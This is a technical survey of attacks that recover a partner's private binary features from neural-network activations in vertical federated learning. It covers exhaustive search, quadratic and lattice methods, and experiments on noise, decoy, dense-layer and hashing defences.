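One-hot encoding can therefore shrink the attacker's search, even though it adds columns. Suppose the social network records eight features and blood type. If blood type is encoded as four one-hot columns, d is 12 and there are 2¹² = 4,096 patterns to try. If it is a single column numbered 1 to 4, d is only 9, but the search for that column has to try 4⁹ = 262,144 patterns.

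Storing a binary feature as two numbers other than 0 and 1 doesn't help the social network. Engineers often rescale all columns to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which might turn "no" and "yes" into −0.8 and 1.25. The retailer doesn't need to know these values. It can subtract one person's row of activations from all the others, as it does to remove constants. The differences in the feature are then either 0 or one other number, so some multiple of that column consists of zeros and ones.

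Involving more companies can make the search much harder. If several passive parties send their activations separately, the retailer attacks each of them in turn. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic method for adding up numbers without revealing them individually, it sees only the sum. For two parties this is

Z = X₁W₁ᵀ + X₂W₂ᵀ,

which is the same as placing the two tables side by side and treating them as one passive party with all the features. Ye and colleagues point out that the attack still works, but d is now the total number of features. For three parties with ten features each, the retailer would need about 3,000 patterns to attack them separately and about a billion to attack the sum. The first layer must also have at least 30 neurons, or the features will generally not lie in the span. Even if the search succeeds, the activations alone do not show which company a recovered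 feature came from.

BlindFL, a privacy framework for vertical federated learning, hides more by showing the active party only the sum of all parties' activations, including its own. The number of features in the entire model is then d. The bank data set has 20 features, so there are about a million patterns instead of 255, which is still few enough to search easily. The forest cover data set has 54 features, or about 10¹⁶ patterns, and 581,012 records. Computing every entry would take about 180,000 years at 100 billion multiplications per second, so an attacker would need early discarding and a lot of hardware, or a method that doesn't enumerate the patterns.

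## Theorems on typical instances that can be solved quickly

The retailer can avoid enumerating patterns by using the fact that v² = v holds only for 0 and 1. This gives one quadratic equation per customer, and with enough customers the retailer can solve them by linear algebra.

### One equation per customer

As in the exhaustive search, let B be a matrix of d independent columns of Z. A column in the span equals Bc for some list c of d coefficients, so its entry for a person with the row b of B is b₁c₁ + … + b_dc_d. If the column is binary, then

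(b₁c₁ + … + b_dc_d)² = b₁c₁ + … + b_dc_d.

Expanding the square gives terms such as b₁²c₁² and 2b₁b₂c₁c₂. The retailer knows b, so treating each product c_ic_j as a separate unknown makes the equation linear. There are d(d+1)/2 products and d coefficients, which makes 65 unknowns for ten features and 5,150 for 100. An exhaustive search over 100 features would have to try about 10³⁰ patterns.

In the four-record example, the entries v₁ and v₂ for the first two users determine the whole column, so they can serve as the coefficients. Users 1 and 2 give v₁² = v₁ and v₂² = v₂. Users 3 and 4 give

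v₁² + 2.8v₁v₂ + 1.96v₂² = v₁ + 1.4v₂
v₁² + 0.8v₁v₂ + 0.16v₂² = v₁ + 0.4v₂.

Replacing v₁² with v₁ and v₂² with v₂ gives v₁v₂ = −0.2v₂ and v₁v₂ = 0.3v₂, which can both hold only if v₂ = 0. The linear equations don't determine v₁, but v₁² = v₁ restricts it to 0 or 1. Setting v₁ = 0 gives the zero column, so the only nonzero solution has v₁ = 1, and its column is the true feature (1,0,1,1).

### Separating several features

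If there are several binary features, each gives a solution to the linear equations, and so does any mixture of these solutions. The algorithm then has to separate the individual features from the mixtures.

Suppose there are two binary features and two neurons with weights (2, 1) and (1, 1). Three customers have the features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so their activations are (2,1), (1,1) and (3,2). Solving the three equations for the products gives

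c₁² = 3c₁ + 2c₂
c₁c₂ = −4c₁ − 3c₂
c₂² = 6c₁ + 5c₂.

The first two lines mean that (c₁, c₂) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (−4, −3), with eigenvalue c₁. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 therefore gives one feature, (1,0,1), and subtracting neuron 1 from twice neuron 2 gives the other, (0,1,1).

If two features had the same c₁, the first matrix couldn't separate them, but the last two lines give a second matrix whose eigenvalue is c₂. With d features there are d such matrices, and finding the eigenvectors they share is called joint diagonalisation.

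Coron and Gini presented this method at the Crypto 2020 conference in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Solving the Hidden Subset Sum Problem*. It works if the d binary features and the products of all pairs of them are linearly independent, which is Schur independence without the constant column. This requires at least d(d+1)/2 records, or 5,050 for 100 features. The method takes on the order of d⁶ operations. For 100 features this is 10¹², or about ten seconds at 100 billion operations per second, ignoring the constant factor.

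The same calculation works if only b of the d features are binary. Each binary feature contributes one independent solution, so the number of records must be at least d(d+3)/2 − b. In the four-record example this minimum is 5 − 1 = 4, so the example had just enough records. By this count, the bank data set's 41,188 records would be enough for about 285 features.

Features with three known values satisfy a cubic equation instead. For ten features, this raises the number of unknowns from 65 to 285.

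### One-hot columns and rare features

One-hot encoding breaks the quadratic method, however many records there are. Nobody has two blood types, so the product of any two of the four blood-type columns is always zero. Each of the six pairs adds a spurious solution, so the solution space has ten dimensions instead of four. The coefficients then no longer determine the products, and the eigenvector step fails. A single feature with 40 categories adds 780 spurious solutions.

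Adding marital status to the four blood-type columns creates another quadratic equation that everyone satisfies. The blood-type columns add up to one, so "married" times their sum equals "married". The five features then have a 12-dimensional space of solutions.

Rare features can have the same effect by chance. Twenty independent features that each apply to 1% of people form 190 pairs. Among 10,000 customers, we should expect about 70 of these pairs to have no customer with both features. The sum of each such pair is a false candidate, so the retailer's difficulty is partly due to a lack of information, not only to a weakness of the method.

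### Radio signals

van der Veen, in *Analytical Method for Blind Binary Signal Separation*, had published essentially the same method in 1997. Several transmitters each send a sequence of 1s and −1s, and each antenna receives a weighted sum of all the signals. The transmitters correspond to the hidden features, the antennas to the neurons and the points in time to the records. Each entry satisfies s² = 1, so the equations contain only products. Their matrix must have rank d(d−1)/2 + 1.

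Van der Veen found that d(d−1)/2 + 1 distinct records, counting a record and its negative as the same, do not always give the necessary rank. For five signals the formula gives 11, but only 13 or more guarantee that rank. For ten signals, even 380 of the 512 possible records can be too few.

These numbers come from the equation (s₁ − s₂)(s₃ − s₄) = 0, which holds whenever signals 1 and 2 agree or signals 3 and 4 agree. Three quarters of all possible records satisfy it (12 of 16 for five signals and 384 of 512 for ten). If the data contain only such records, the equation adds a spurious solution. Random records are very unlikely to all satisfy it, but a business rule could impose a similar pattern on a customer table.

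The method also tolerates noise. In simulations with four transmitters, six antennas and 100 points in time, its error rate was close to that of an iterative method that started from the true weights. It did worse when the noise was strong, because squaring the data amplifies the noise.

### Hidden subset sums

Coron and Gini needed the quadratic method for a problem in cryptography. In the hidden subset sum problem, an observer sees a single column

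h = α₁x₁ + … + α_dx_d (mod M),

where x₁, …, x_d are hidden binary columns, α₁, …, α_d are hidden whole-number weights and M is a large known number. "Mod M" means that only the remainder after division by M is visible. Phong Nguyen and Jacques Stern studied this problem in 1999 to break a fast generator of random numbers for digital signatures. For the retailer, it would correspond to seeing just one neuron.

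Their attack first looks for lists u of small whole numbers for which the weighted sum u·h is zero mod M. For such a list, α₁(u·x₁) + … + α_d(u·x_d) is also zero mod M. The numbers u·x_i are small because u is small and x_i is binary. A combination of huge random weights with such small coefficients would almost never be zero mod M by chance, so every u·x_i must be zero. Each list u is therefore orthogonal to all the hidden columns x_i, and enough of these lists determine the columns' span.

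A retailer with enough neurons already has the span, so it can skip this step and only has to find the binary columns in that span. Nguyen and Stern did this by looking for very short vectors, which takes exponential time. They recovered up to 90 hidden columns. Coron and Gini used the same approach with newer software and recovered 170 in seven and a half hours. The quadratic method recovered about 250 in a few hours on one PC, but it requires about d²/2 records, while Nguyen and Stern's requires only 2d.

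Coron and Gini assumed that random features satisfy the rank condition, and it held in all their experiments. Luh's theorem on Schur independence now justifies this assumption for large numbers of independent, balanced features.

Coron and Gini had earlier found another method and proved that it runs in polynomial time (*Provably Solving the Hidden Subset Sum Problem via Statistical Learning*, 2021). If all features are binary, the records are corners of a d-dimensional cube, and the unknown weights stretch and tilt this cube. The method combines records to obtain points from inside the tilted cube, estimates its edges from the distribution of those points, and rounds the resulting features to 0 or 1. In practice, they used a standard program for separating independent signals and again reached 250 columns. The proof requires the features to be statistically independent and balanced, which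 is stronger than requiring linear independence. Correlated features such as marriage and home ownership don't meet this requirement.

The first step of Nguyen and Stern's attack is relevant to a retailer with fewer neurons than features, because the span of Z then does not contain the features. But it needs very long numbers, about 1,360 bits for 100 features by Coron and Gini's formula. Notarnicola and Wiese (2021) showed in *The Hidden Lattice Problem* that the required length is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observed combinations, so 50 neurons would need only about 30 bits each. However, their method requires exact whole-number sums and random weights, while neural networks use rounded sums and learned weights.

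### One binary column and few records

Now suppose only one feature is binary and the others are continuous. By the uniqueness theorem for continuous columns, d + 1 records are enough to make the true feature the only nonzero candidate. For 100 features that is 101 records, but the quadratic method needs at least 5,149. Many researchers believed that no fast method could find the feature from only d + 1 records.

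Researchers have studied a random version of the problem, in which a column of 1s and −1s is hidden in the space spanned by that column and d − 1 columns of independent, normally distributed numbers. Nobody knows how to prove that such random instances are hard assuming only that P ≠ NP, so researchers prove that particular families of methods fail. Spectral methods compute the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data. Low-degree methods, which include most spectral methods, compute polynomials of the data whose degree grows only logarithmically. Sum-of-squares methods replace equations such as v² = 1 with a series of increasingly large convex optimisation problems.

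Zadik, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, compared the known limits with their own result:

| Method | Result | Records for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | succeeds well above d² | 10,000 |
| Low-degree polynomials | fail well below d² | 10,000 |
| Sum of squares | fails well below d^1.5 | 1,000 |
| Lattice reduction | succeeds at d + 1 | 101 |
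| Any method | cannot reliably find the coefficients at d − 1 | 99 |

The sum-of-squares result is about a slightly different task, which is to prove that a purely random span contains no column of 1s and −1s. Researchers had conjectured that the true limit for this family was also about d².

The lattice method's failure probability shrinks exponentially in d. The method works for a hidden column of arbitrary whole numbers up to 2^d in size, so it covers columns of zeros and ones.

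### How lattice reduction finds the column

Any d + 1 records in d dimensions are linearly dependent. In the four-record example, this is why every column in the span satisfies v₃ = v₁ + 1.4v₂. Multiplying by 5 gives

5v₁ + 7v₂ − 5v₃ = 0.

The retailer is looking for zeros and ones that solve this equation, so this is a small subset sum problem. Many lists of integers solve it, but the true feature's entries for these users, (1,0,1), are the shortest nonzero solution, with a length of 1.41. The shortest solution that isn't a multiple of that one is (3,−5,−4), with a length of 7.07.

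A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, which are called its basis. To find the short solution, the retailer can use the basis

(1, 0, 0, 5000), (0, 1, 0, 7000), (0, 0, 1, −5000).

The last coordinate is 1,000 times the left side of the equation. Any combination that violates the equation therefore has length at least 1,000, so a short vector in the lattice must be a solution.

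The LLL algorithm, named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, finds short lattice vectors. It repeatedly shortens basis vectors by subtracting whole-number multiples of other basis vectors, and reorders them when a later one has become short enough. Here one step is enough, because adding the third vector to the first gives (1, 0, 1, 0).

LLL runs in polynomial time, but in d dimensions it only guarantees finding a vector at most 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest one. That is good enough if every vector that isn't a multiple of the true solution is longer than that. Zadik and colleagues proved that this almost always holds for random data if the coefficients in the equation are precise enough. Their algorithm keeps about d⁴(log d)² binary digits after the point, which is more than 50,000 for ten features.

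### Why small noise defeats LLL

With noise, the true column no longer solves the equation exactly, and many false ones come equally close. Suppose there are 30 features and 31 records, and the coefficients are all about 1 in size. There are about two billion ways to choose the signs, and about 300 of them give a sum within a millionth of zero. If noise moves the true sum by a millionth, the equation is no longer enough to identify the true signs. LLL's search also includes larger whole numbers, so far more false solutions come this close.

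More records would make the true column distinguishable again, but LLL still needs nearly exact equations. A similar algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane uses 2d records and tolerates only noise exponentially small in d. 32-bit activations have rounding errors of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of their size, which is too large for this kind of guarantee when there are many features.

There is some evidence that noise makes the problem hard for any algorithm, not just LLL. In a related problem, the hidden column takes many equally spaced values plus a little noise. A fast method for that problem would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

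Ding and Hua (2023), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem*, studied statistical-query methods, which have no access to individual records. Each query returns an average over the data, with a small error. In the hidden column, a share ρ of the entries is nonzero, with random signs. Ding and Hua proved that if ρ is much larger than 1/√d and there are fewer than about ρ²d² records, such methods need more queries than any fixed power of d, both without noise and with noise below d⁻¹⁰⁰.

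Without noise, LLL solves the problem even where these methods fail, so the lower bound doesn't show that the problem is hard. With noise of size 1/d^c for some constant c, LLL no longer helps, and Ding and Hua take their result as a prediction that no fast method exists. The prediction applies only to very large d. Just below the threshold, their example requires about exp(d^0.001) queries, which is less than three even for a million features.

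A retailer with eight features and thousands of customers doesn't need LLL, because it has far more than d² records. The random model assumes that the other features are normally distributed and independent of the hidden one, but in real tables ages are whole numbers, incomes are skewed, and both depend on marital status. As before, training the network makes no difference as long as W keeps full column rank.

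### Known weights and half the unknowns

When the observer knows the weights, the theorems instead assume that the weights are random, and most of them allow any binary record. The observer has k equations in d binary unknowns, where k is less than d.

An easy approach is to let each unknown take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This turns the search into a linear program, which can be solved quickly. If the program has only one solution, it must be the true record. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and 3 and activation 2. The only binary solution is (1,0), but the linear program also allows (0, 2/3). If the weights are 2 and −3 and the activation is still 2, the program allows only (1,0), because the second unknown would have to be negative if the first were below 1.

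*Reconstruction of Binary Functions and Shapes from Incomplete Frequency Information* (Mao, 2011) gives the general condition. The linear program recovers the true record if and only if at least one activation changes whenever some of the record's 1s are lowered, some of its 0s are raised, or both, with all values kept between 0 and 1.

For random weights, this happens with high probability once k exceeds half of d. *Recovery of a Sparse Integer Solution to an Underdetermined System* (Jayram, Pal and Arya, 2011) credits Olvi Mangasarian and Benjamin Recht with this threshold. If the signs of the weights are random, a formula by David Donoho and Jared Tanner implies that the probability of success equals the chance of getting fewer than k heads in d − 1 fair coin tosses. For 100 features, this probability is about 2% with 40 neurons, 50% with 50 and 98% with 60.

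The formula requires that any k columns of the weight matrix are linearly independent and that flipping the signs of any columns leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged. Trained weights need not satisfy either condition. For instance, training might give two similar features nearly the same weights in every neuron, so no method could reliably tell from the activations which one a person has.

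### Records with few ones

One-hot encoded records contain very few 1s. Twenty categorical features with 50 categories each give 1,000 columns, and each person's record has a 1 in exactly 20 of them. For such records, the observer can look for the solution of the linear program whose entries have the smallest sum.

Jayram, Pal and Arya tested this with up to 1,600 unknowns. Their motivation was a problem in electricity networks, where a utility knows the consumption of each household and the total load on a cable, and wants to find out which households are connected to it. From the results, they conjectured that the method needs dH(s/d)/2 equations, where s is the number of 1s and

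H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For the one-hot example, this gives about 71 neurons instead of 500. *Recovery of Binary Sparse Signals with Biased Measurement Matrices* (Flinth and Keiper, 2018) has a formula for normally distributed weights that gives about 87. By either estimate, a first layer of 200 neurons with random weights would be enough to reveal the record, though it is much too narrow for ordinary algebra. The observer could manage with even fewer neurons by adding the equations that require each group of 50 columns to sum to one.

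Flinth and Keiper also proved that when the weights have a positive average, the number of neurons only has to grow in proportion to log d times the number of 1s or 0s, whichever is smaller. Under the same assumptions, the error in the recovered record is at most proportional to the noise in the activations. If the noise is small enough, rounding each entry to 0 or 1 gives the exact record, so this method is less sensitive to noise than LLL.

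The observer may not need the values of the activations. Mazumdar and Sangwan (2025), in *Exact Recovery of Sparse Binary Vectors from Generalized Linear Measurements*, considered an observer who learns only the sign of each noisy sum. For each feature, their method multiplies each neuron's sign by the feature's weight in that neuron, adds up the results, and picks the s features with the highest totals. With normally distributed weights, it recovers the record with high probability from on the order of (s + σ²) log d neurons, where σ² is the variance of the noise. So a nonlinear step that hides the size of the sums but not their signs may offer little protection when the weights are known and the record has few 1s.

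Mazumdar and Sangwan repeat a conjecture that, for normally distributed weights, no fast method can succeed with far fewer neurons than this, even without noise. The conjecture appears to be false without noise, since Zadik and colleagues cite earlier work in which lattice reduction solves that case from a single measurement.

### One neuron with long random weights

Lattice reduction can solve the known-weights problem with a single neuron because that problem is a subset sum problem. In 1985, Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko proved that LLL solves almost all subset sum problems with d random whole-number weights if each weight has more than about 0.21d² bits. Such problems have low density, meaning few weights compared with the number of bits in each. When the weights are this long, two different records almost never have nearly the same sum, so the true record is much shorter than any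 false solution.

Joux and Węgrzycki (2024), in *Improving Lagarias-Odlyzko Algorithm For Average-Case Subset Sum*, cut the required number of bits in half. Their method turns one equation with large weights into d equations with small ones. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 77 and 97. Multiplying both by 33 and taking remainders mod 47 gives 3 and 5. Multiplying by 17 instead gives −7 and 4, if we write the remainder 40 as −7. For an activation of 174, the same steps give 8 and −3, so

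3x₁ + 5x₂ = 8
−7x₁ + 4x₂ = −3.

These equations hold exactly, not just mod 47, because the left sides are too small to wrap around when the unknowns are 0 or 1. The only solution is (1,1).

Lattice reduction finds suitable multipliers, which depend only on the weights. An observer would therefore run the reduction once per neuron and then recover each customer's record with a single matrix multiplication. By contrast, Lagarias and Odlyzko's method needs a new lattice reduction for every activation.

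For 100 features, the leading term is about 2,075 bits in the older bound and about 1,040 in the newer one, far more than the 32 bits of a typical network weight. An observer could join the weights of several neurons into longer numbers, but this works only if the activations are exact sums, and networks round them. Both theorems also assume the weights are uniformly random, which trained weights are not.

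When the weights are too short for these theorems, the known methods take exponential time. For random weights, Gao, Feng and colleagues give the best rate in *Subset Balancing and Generalized Subset Sum via Lattices* (2026), about 2^(0.283d) steps under unproven assumptions. Ignoring smaller factors, this is about 300 million steps for 100 features, compared with about 10¹⁵ at the worst-case rate of 2^(d/2).

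The paper's own results are for unknowns that can take any whole-number value from −t to t. For random weights, its algorithm takes about 2^(6.2d) steps however large t is, while the standard approach slows down as t grows. This advantage matters only for features with a very large range of values. For binary features, the algorithm is far slower than trying all 2^d records.

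## Experiments on tabular data split between two parties

Real customer tables are neither random nor chosen to be difficult, so we need experiments to find out how well the search works on them. Ye and colleagues ran it on seven public data sets, five in their 2022 preprint and six in the journal version, with four in both. Without noise, the search recovered every binary feature exactly.

### Exact recovery on seven data sets

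Each data set was a single table, and Ye and colleagues simulated the two parties by dividing its columns between them.

| Data set | The model predicts | Records | Passive party's features | Binary ones | First-layer neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | whether a client will open a term deposit | 41,188 | 8 | 1 (type of contact) | 60 |
| Credit | whether a cardholder will default | 30,000 | 10 | 1 (gender) | 100 |
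| Nursery | the rating of a nursery-school application | 12,960 | 6 | 1 (family finances) | 200 |
| Covertype | the type of forest | 581,012 | 10 | 4 (one-hot) | 200 |
| Mushroom | whether a mushroom is poisonous | 8,124 | 15 | 5 | 300 |
| Covid | whether a person has Covid | 5,434 | 12 | 12 | 200 |
| Monkey-pox | whether a patient has monkeypox | 25,000 | 8 | 8 | 100 |

Ye and colleagues trained networks with two or three hidden layers on 90% of the records, making 100 passes through the data. They repeated each experiment 20 times. After training, they fed the whole table through the network and gave the resulting activations to the search.

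On Bank, Credit and Nursery, the search returned only the one true feature. On Mushroom, Ye and colleagues report that it returned all five true features. On Covertype, it returned the four one-hot columns and all their sums, 15 columns in total. For Covid and Monkey-pox, they report that the search found all the true features, but not whether it found any others.

These results support two assumptions behind the attack. The first is that trained weight matrices keep full column rank. Otherwise, some binary features would probably have dropped out of the span, and the search would have missed them. The second is that accidental binary combinations are uncommon in real tables. Otherwise, the search would have returned extra columns on the first three data sets.

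Two of the tables do not represent customer data well, however. Monkey-pox is synthetic, and Nursery contains every combination of its eight attributes exactly once (3 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 12,960), so almost every false candidate conflicts with at least one record. In a real table, some combinations would be rare or missing.

The experiments are also too small for the search to be difficult. With 15 features, there are only 32,767 patterns to try. The feature counts are this low partly because Ye and colleagues seem to have stored most categories as single numbers. One-hot encoding would turn Nursery's eight attributes into 27 columns. Covertype is the only data set in which the passive party has one-hot columns, and it has just one group of four. If the passive party had hundreds of one-hot columns, the attacker would face a far longer search and a great many sums, but none of these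 experiments covers that case.

### Gaussian noise and blind guesses

In the simplest defence, the passive party adds independent noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each activation. It also does this throughout training, so the network learns from noisy activations.

Ye and colleagues attacked the noisy activations with the regression version of their search. They measured success by attack accuracy, the share of records on which the column found by the search agrees with a true feature. If the passive party has several binary features, they use the one that matches best. For Covertype, they also compare the column with the sums of one-hot columns.

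On Bank, accuracy fell from 100% to 88.1% at σ = 0.1 and to 65.3% at σ = 0.3. Ye and colleagues conclude that noise doesn't protect the data satisfactorily, partly because average accuracy on Bank never drops below 60%. But an attacker who ignored the activations and guessed "cellular" as the type of contact for every client would be right for 26,144 of the 41,188 clients in the public Bank file, or 63.5%. Guessing the more common value would be right 60.4% of the time on Credit, where 18,112 of the 30,000 cardholders are women, and 50% of the time on Nursery, where the two values of the financial feature are equally common.

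| Data set | Blind guess | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.3 | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 0.7 | Noise of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 63.5% | 88.1% | 65.3% | 64.1% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Credit | 60.4% | 61.7% | 53.4% | 50.6% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Nursery | 50.0% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 54.7% |
| Covertype | 100% | 97.7% | 92.0% | 75.5% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Covid | not reported | 98.4% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 76.4% | 71.5% |
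| Monkey-pox | not reported | 96.9% | 74.3% | 63.1% | 60.5% | 57.2% |

On Bank, the attack clearly beats a blind guess only at σ = 0.1. On Credit, it barely beats a blind guess at that noise level and does worse than one when there is more noise. A column that scores below the blind guess can still contain some information, but the attacker would make fewer mistakes by guessing blindly. Nursery is the clearest case of a leak that remains despite the noise, though the leak is small.

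The Covertype figures are almost uninformative because of how the scoring works. Every plot of land lies in exactly one of four wilderness areas, so the four one-hot columns add up to a column of ones. That sum counts as a correct answer, so an attacker who writes 1 for every record scores 100%. Even the useless column (1,0,…,0), which the algorithm can return, scores about 95%, because the smallest area contains only 29,884 of the 581,012 records. Ye and colleagues warn that accuracy on Covertype sometimes exceeded 95% even when the average was below 70%, "which means most of the input samples are leaked". Those high scores may only mean that the algorithm returned a nearly constant column.

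The score is the best match among 12 columns for Covid and 8 for Monkey-pox, so it should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more common value in the most lopsided column. Ye and colleagues don't report how common that value is in each column. The accuracies above 95% at σ = 0.1 probably reflect real recovery, unless one of the columns is almost constant.

The noise also makes the model less accurate:

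| Data set | No noise | Noise of 0.3 | Noise of 0.7 | Noise of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 90.9% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Credit | 82.5% | 82.0% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| Nursery | 100.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 94.7% |
| Covertype | 95.3% | 88.8% | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Covid | 98.7% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Monkey-pox | 70.2% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 69.3% |

About 88.7% of the Bank clients did not open a deposit, so a model that always predicts "no" is right that often, and the full model is only 2.2 percentage points more accurate. Noise of 0.3 removes about a fifth of this advantage and noise of 0.9 more than half, although the absolute losses in accuracy are small. Still, on Bank and Credit, noise of 0.3 reduces this particular attack to roughly a blind guess or worse with a modest loss of accuracy, which is a better result for the defence than Ye and colleagues suggest in their summary.

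A stronger attack might change that. The paper's algorithm uses only d columns of activations, although Bank has 60 neurons for 8 features. Slawski and colleagues' noisy search uses all the columns, which averages out much of the noise. The active party could also request a prediction for the same person several times. If the passive party draws fresh noise each time, averaging nine predictions reduces noise of 0.3 to 0.1.

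### Hiding features behind a decoy

Ye and colleagues' own defence, which they call masquerade, makes the search find a false feature. It has two parts.

The first is to reduce the rank of the weight matrix. The passive party replaces W with a product PQ, where P is k × (d − 1) and Q is (d − 1) × d. Q turns each person's d features into d − 1 numbers, and only these numbers affect the activations. The span of Z therefore loses one dimension, and in general the true features no longer lie in it.

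The second part fills the missing dimension. For each record x the passive party flips a coin to get a bit a, which is 0 or 1, and sends

z = PQx + au,

where u is a list of k weights, one for each neuron. The column of random bits is the decoy. Training adjusts P, Q and u together.

The preprint explains why the search finds the decoy. Without the decoy, the d columns of activations that the attacker picks would have rank d − 1, so some linear combination of them would be zero in every row. Adding the decoy turns that combination into a multiple of the column of random bits, which the attacker can rescale into a perfect binary feature.

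In the four-record example, suppose the social network's Q simply adds the two features together. Neuron 1 receives this sum plus the decoy, and neuron 2 receives twice the sum minus the decoy:

| User | Sum of features | Decoy | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The retailer doubles the first neuron's column, subtracts the second and divides by 3, which gives (1,1,0,1). This is the only nonzero binary column in the span, but it matches the true feature, (1,0,1,1), for only two of the four users. The retailer can't detect the error from the rank either, because Z has rank 2 with or without the defence.

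Both parts are necessary. If the social network added a decoy without reducing the rank, the search would return the decoy along with the true features.

With one decoy, attack accuracy was between 50.0% and 51.3% on the six data sets in the journal version, as expected from random guessing. The highest figure is for Covid, where chance alone puts the score slightly above 50% because it is the best match among 12 columns.

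### The adaptive attack

An attacker who suspects a decoy can get around it. Ye and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that a single decoy "does not ensure absolute security", and they tested this attack in the journal version.

The attacker runs the search, finds the decoy, and keeps only the records in which the decoy is 0, about half of them. For these records au is zero, so the activations are just PQx. The true features still don't lie exactly in the remaining span, which has only d − 1 dimensions. But keeping the combinations of features that matter most for the prediction helps reduce the training loss, so a useful feature may lie close to the span, where the regression version of the search can find it. The attacker can use a similar method on the records in which the decoy is 1.

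| Data set | Blind guess | One decoy | Two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 63.5% | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| Credit | 60.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

These accuracies are far higher than blind guessing would give, so one or two decoys offer very little protection against an attacker who knows about the defence.

Ye and colleagues respond to the attack by adding more decoys. With m decoys, the attacker has to find records that agree on all m bits. There are 2^m possible combinations, so on average only n/2^m of the n records share one. If m is at least log₂ n, that average is one record or less, and the attacker has nothing left to search. Bank has 41,188 records, so it needs 16 decoys, since 2¹⁶ = 65,536 is the first power of two above that. Ye and colleagues describe this number as the minimum that ensures data security.

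But the argument covers only attackers who select records with identical decoys. An attacker who has found the decoys could estimate their effects and subtract them. The effect of a decoy on a neuron is approximately the neuron's average activation when the bit is 1 minus its average when the bit is 0. Since the bits are coin flips, unrelated to the features, all other influences nearly cancel in this difference. With 41,188 records, the typical error of the estimate is about 1% of the spread of the activations. After subtracting all 16 effects, the attacker has approximately PQx for every client, as in the successful attack on one decoy.

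Finding the decoys is feasible. The span for Bank has 7 + 16 = 23 dimensions, which gives about 8 million patterns, and searching them takes less than two minutes at 100 billion multiplications per second. Ye and colleagues didn't test this attack, so its accuracy is unknown. But more decoys can't move the true features further from the span, because each decoy only adds a dimension to it. The preprint left open how to protect the features against every attack without making the model worse, and that assessment still seems right.

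### What the decoys cost

The random bits act as noise in training, so the model usually becomes less accurate. The table uses the smallest number of decoys that satisfies the log₂ n rule.

| Data set | Decoys | Model accuracy without defence | With decoys | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 16 | 90.9% | 89.8% | 12% |
| Credit | 15 | 82.5% | 81.2% | 11% |
| Nursery | 14 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 10% |
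| Covertype | 20 | 95.3% | 95.6% | 10% |
| Covid | 13 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 8% |
| Monkey-pox | 15 | 70.2% | 67.3% | 10% |

Training takes only slightly longer because the defence changes just the first layer, and the parties exchange the same amount of data.

The decoys do not reduce accuracy on Covertype, which fits Ye and colleagues' description of the loss as negligible. On Bank, however, they remove half of the model's advantage over always answering "no". On Credit, accuracy falls to 78.1% with 25 decoys, barely better than never predicting a default, which would be right for about 77.9% of cardholders.

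Compared with noise of σ = 0.9, the decoys are much cheaper on Covertype, about equally expensive on Bank and more expensive on Monkey-pox.

### Dense layers and hashed activations

Semenov and colleagues proposed using dense layers on the passive side, a defence that needs neither noise nor decoys. In their image experiments, dense networks were almost as accurate as convolutional ones on MNIST (98.4% against 98.7%) and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing (88.3% against 89.2%). The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 (89.3% against 93.6%).

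Whether the dense layers protected the Fashion-MNIST images depends on the measure. The dense network's reconstructions had a lower mean squared error than the convolutional network's (0.19 against 0.37), which suggests they were better. But they were much worse on the similarity measure that Semenov and colleagues prefer (361 against 169, where lower is better). Semenov and colleagues attribute the high error of the convolutional reconstructions to differences in background brightness.

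In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the search recovered every binary feature even though the passive party had a single dense layer, the design that resisted both attacks on images.

Another approach is to send much less information. In *HashVFL*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had each party send only the signs of its final values, as a short code of 1s and −1s. A normalisation step first shifts the values so that roughly half of the records get each sign. The sign function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, which would stop training, so Qiu and colleagues pass the gradients back as if the sign function weren't there.

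The experiments use the shortest codes the task allows, with four bits for ten classes and one bit for two. A single bit can divide people into only two groups, so it cannot reveal eight independent features, but it can still reveal one. If marital status were the best predictor of the label among the social network's features, training might well produce a bit that encodes who is married.

Qiu and colleagues tested the defence on two tables, one with 6,819 records and 95 attributes for predicting company bankruptcies, and one with 100,000 records for predicting clicks on advertisements. With the defence, the model's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 69.3% on the first and from 70.7% to 72.9% on the second. The first improvement is misleading because they had balanced the two classes by duplicating records, so random guessing would be right half the time and the unprotected model had learned almost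 nothing. On the image and text data, where the unprotected models worked, hashing lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points.

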